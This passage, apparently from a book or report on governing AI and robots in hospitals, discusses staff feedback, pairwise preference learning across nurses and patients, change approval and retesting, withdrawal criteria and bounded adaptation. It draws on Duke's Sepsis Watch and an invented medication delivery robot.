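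Workarounds are another source of feedback. Soon after the launch, the nurses began using a standard paper form alongside the application. The team took this as a clue to what the software lacked and did not try to get rid of the form. In January 2019, it extended the comment field from 80 characters to 200, let nurses comment on any patient at any time, and marked treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given.

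It is easy to count how often staff override a system, but hard to tell why. A nurse might mute the invented delivery robot because she thought its announcement was wrong, because she found it correct but too loud, or because she already knew about the drug. It would help if the robot asked which of these three reasons applied, as long as it asked only occasionally.

A lack of complaints is even more ambiguous. Suppose complaints about the invented robot fall from 12 in its first month to two in its sixth, while deliveries fall from 400 to 60. The complaint rate has risen slightly, from 3 to 3.3 per 100 deliveries. Staff have gone back to walking to the pharmacy and no longer see any point in complaining, but a ward manager who sees only the number of complaints might conclude that they have got used to the robot. The hospital should therefore report complaints alongside use, and ask people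 who have stopped using the robot why.

People can also stop looking at the feedback channel. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025) describes a short lesson offered to nurses through a sepsis alert in the electronic record. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lesson received 30 views. A feedback form behind the same alert would probably have done no better. Fear can also keep people from reporting problems, as with the Danish employee who said that nobody could tell the technical manager about his robots' faults. Staff are more likely to keep reporting problems if someone other than the system's sponsor reads the reports and tells them what changed.

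### Learning from paired comparisons

Feedback can also train the system directly. People often find it hard to rate a robot's behaviour out of ten but easy to say which of two behaviours they prefer. A team can show them two short videos of the same delivery, record each choice, and use the choices to calculate a score, r, for each behaviour. A common model links the scores to the choices like this:

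P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have the same score, the formula gives a 50% probability that A is chosen over B. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 100%. Software looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The robot can then use the scores to choose between behaviours, or engineers can use them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

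Learning from pairwise comparisons can capture preferences that are hard to write as a formula. In the narrow turn that Trepella and colleagues tested, people preferred a robot that came closer to them over one that kept its distance. A social cost function based only on distance would have got that wrong. The labour-ward software built by Gombolay and colleagues also learned from pairwise comparisons, but it took them from nurses' decisions instead of asking nurses for their opinions.

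The difficulty is deciding whose choices to combine. Suppose that, at the invented station, behaviour A is to announce every night delivery aloud and behaviour B is to send the nurse a message. Ninety per cent of nurses prefer A, because they are often in another room. Only 20% of patients prefer it, because it wakes them. Rearranging the formula gives the score gap for each group:

rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

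| Whose choices | Share preferring A | Score gap, rA − rB |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90% | 2.20 |
| Patients | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both groups, counted equally | 55% | 0.20 |

Hardly anyone is indifferent to announcements, even though the pooled gap of 0.20 looks like a mild shared preference for them. A robot that always chose the higher-scoring behaviour would announce every delivery and go against the preferences of four patients in five. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because a million choices in the same proportions would still give 55%.

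The result also depends on who answers. Nurses are easier to reach than sleeping patients. If they supply 90 of every 100 comparisons, the pooled share rises to 83% and the gap to 1.59, which would look like strong support for waking patients.

A team should therefore calculate separate scores for each group and look at the differences before combining them. Where the groups disagree this sharply, the body accountable for the robot has to decide, as it does with conflicts that arise before deployment. The team can still use the comparisons to test a third option, such as a device that vibrates in the nurse's pocket.

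Even the separate scores leave out how much people care. The nurses' gap of 2.20 means that they mostly agree with one another, not that each of them feels strongly. A patient who cannot get back to sleep counts the same as one who finds the voice mildly irritating. The scores are also unreliable for behaviour that nobody has compared. A robot that searches for the highest score might never go near the station because the model rates that highly for everyone, so limits such as the deadline for urgent drugs should stay outside the scoring.

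### Who may change a rule, and what to test again

At Duke, a governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders set priorities and approved every change. The rapid response nurse had been making follow-up calls to a charge nurse, who was expected to pass the message to the patient's bedside nurse. One early change was to call the bedside nurse directly, because that nurse would give the antibiotics.

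A committee is a sensible place for such decisions, but it would be slow if it also had to approve the volume of a loudspeaker. The invented hospital could match the approval and the testing to the size of the change:

| Change | Who approves it | What the team tests again |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or wording of an announcement | Ward manager | The scripted scenes with announcements, by day and at night |
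| A rule's condition, time limit or exception | The rule's owner | The whole rule set for conflicts, then every scene that involves the rule |
| The weight given to personal space | Ward manager, with staff and patient representatives | Corridor passes, counted from zero |
| A new sensor, a retrained model or a supplier's update | The accountable body | All scripted scenes, then two weeks of running without acting on the results |
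| A new ward | The accountable body | Every test that depends on the layout, the staff or the patients |

Anyone, including a cleaner or a visitor, should be able to propose a change to the specification. Anyone on shift should also be able to switch the robot off without approval, because waiting for a committee could be dangerous.

A supplier's update deserves a full test even if the supplier has tested it thoroughly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated the second version of a model that hundreds of American hospitals use. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the model's performance varied considerably between institutions, and it produced many false alerts for each correct one. The researchers advised hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

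Even when a model predicts accurately at a new site, most of this work remains to be done. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments in another health system. The model had a 91% to 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen case of sepsis above a case without it. This is good evidence about the predictions, but past records cannot show who would phone whom or whether the doctors would listen.

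Retraining can introduce errors because a system's alerts can change the outcomes in its records. If Sepsis Watch prompts a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the record. A model retrained on such records could stop flagging the kind of patients it had helped. Sendak and colleagues identified this problem and left it for future research. The invented robot could have a simpler version of this problem. If it avoids the station during handover, it will collect no complaints about handover, and someone analysing the complaints later might conclude that deliveries at that time bother nobody.

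Each version of a rule needs a number, a date, the name of whoever approved it, the reason for the change and the tests it passed. An entry for D1, the delivery rule, might read:

> "Version 3 of D1 applies from 4 March. If nobody opens the message within five minutes, the robot also alerts the ward's second nurse. We made this change because the night nurse had left her device on the counter. The ward manager approved it. We checked the rule set for conflicts and repeated the staged night delivery six times. Reloading the file of 10 January restores version 2."

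The last sentence matters because some changes make things worse. The robot's logs should also record which version was running, so that people can tell whether an incident happened under the old rule or the new one.

Staff need a shorter document. Duke produced a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels, that listed the version number, the intended use and warnings. It stated, for instance, that the team had not trained the model on intensive care patients.

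### When to withdraw the system

The Model Facts sheet also included an instruction for hospitals to stop using the model if clinical staff raised concerns about how people were using it, or if its performance deteriorated. Before the launch, Duke's clinical team set targets and talked openly about switching the system off if it missed them. An outside board oversaw the system's safety.

Targets need to be more specific than "staff raise concerns", because some staff will always have concerns. The invented hospital could suspend the robot immediately if it gives a drug to the wrong person or blocks a resuscitation team, and keep it out of service until the accountable body has reviewed the cause. Problems that develop more slowly need a deadline for fixing them. For example, the robot would stop carrying urgent drugs if staff left more than one in ten urgent messages unanswered for two months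 running and one revision had not fixed this.

That last example is a partial withdrawal, in which a hospital removes a robot from one ward, shift or task and keeps it where it works. Partial withdrawal is easier to agree to, but it can also let the hospital avoid ever admitting failure. The robot might still be carrying linen around a basement years later because nobody wants to write off the cost.

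Withdrawal is only possible if the work can continue without the system. If the hospital has cut its porters' hours, removing the robot on a Friday leaves nobody to carry the weekend's medication. The plan should name who takes over and have them rehearse, for example by running one shift a month without the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project that cannot satisfy its norms as a positive outcome. The people who bought the system may not see it that way, which is a good reason to agree on the conditions for withdrawal early.

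### Letting the system adapt by itself

A committee that meets monthly can't respond to every patient's habits. A person joining the ward would pick up its customs within days. Calinescu and colleagues argue that AI agents will need similar flexibility, because some preferences remain unknown until the system is in use. The robot might learn that patients in one bay like to chat in the evenings and those in another want quiet from eight o'clock.

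A robot that adapts after deployment can lose the guarantees that the team established earlier, because a conflict check applies only to the rules and time limits that were checked. For example, the home-care robot ALMI was banned from calling for help for four minutes after a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute so that the robot could respond to a smoke alarm in time. If the robot then learned that its user hated being fussed over and lengthened the ban to four minutes again, the original conflict would return, even though each step suited her wishes.

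Keeping adaptation fast enough to be useful while preserving such guarantees is still an open problem, according to Calinescu and colleagues. One cautious solution is to let the robot adjust only within a range that the team has checked in advance. The invented robot could choose any volume between two limits and any waiting place from a list of three, and the team would check every combination before deployment. The robot could not change who may open the drawer or how soon a nurse must learn about an urgent drug. The drawback is that it also could not adopt a custom that nobody thought to include.

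The robot could still propose changes outside the range. It might suggest a later delivery round on one ward, reporting that nurses there press "later" for nearly every delivery before nine in the morning. A person would then approve or reject the change. Engineers can make an approved change to a guardrail without fully retraining the system, so it need not take long.

How quickly a robot adapts also matters. Calinescu and colleagues point out that sensors and software make decisions in fractions of a second, whereas something like consent may need renewing only after days or weeks. A robot could store a patient's wishes for the length of her stay, since a patient who stays for three days cannot wait for it to gather months of evidence. It could change the ward's settings only after several weeks of consistent feedback from more than one group, so that one night of angry feedback does not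 make its behaviour unpredictable.

A robot that adapts to a ward can copy the ward's bad habits, as can one that learns by imitation. The robot may also learn most from whoever corrects it most often, which favours confident staff over patients who cannot reach the controls. Someone should therefore compare what the robot has learned on different wards and be able to reset it.

### When the hospital should change instead

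Some feedback describes a fault in the organisation. At Duke, emergency physicians and rapid response nurses had hardly worked together before, and a better model would not have changed that. The hospital had to create a new nursing role, train people for it and give them time to do it. In Mitchell's hospital, a more accurate model would help, but so would changing the policy that requires bedside staff to check every alert.

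It helps to ask what each piece of repair work achieves. When a Duke nurse read the patient's record before phoning, she added judgement that the model lacked. That work deserves paid time and recognition, and automating it could make the warnings worse. When she searched for the right doctor's phone number, she was only making up for missing information. Duke addressed this by improving the number list on the tablet and using a function in the electronic record that shows which physician to call first.

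The distinction is less clear for emotional work. A nurse who asks a doctor how the shift is going before mentioning sepsis is being considerate, but she is also managing a hierarchy in which doctors might not welcome a blunt warning from a nurse. Better software could make her warnings more accurate, but only the hospital can make it normal for doctors to take them seriously without the small talk. Several physicians asked Sandhu for feedback on cases they had missed and the system had caught, and the hospital could start by providing it.
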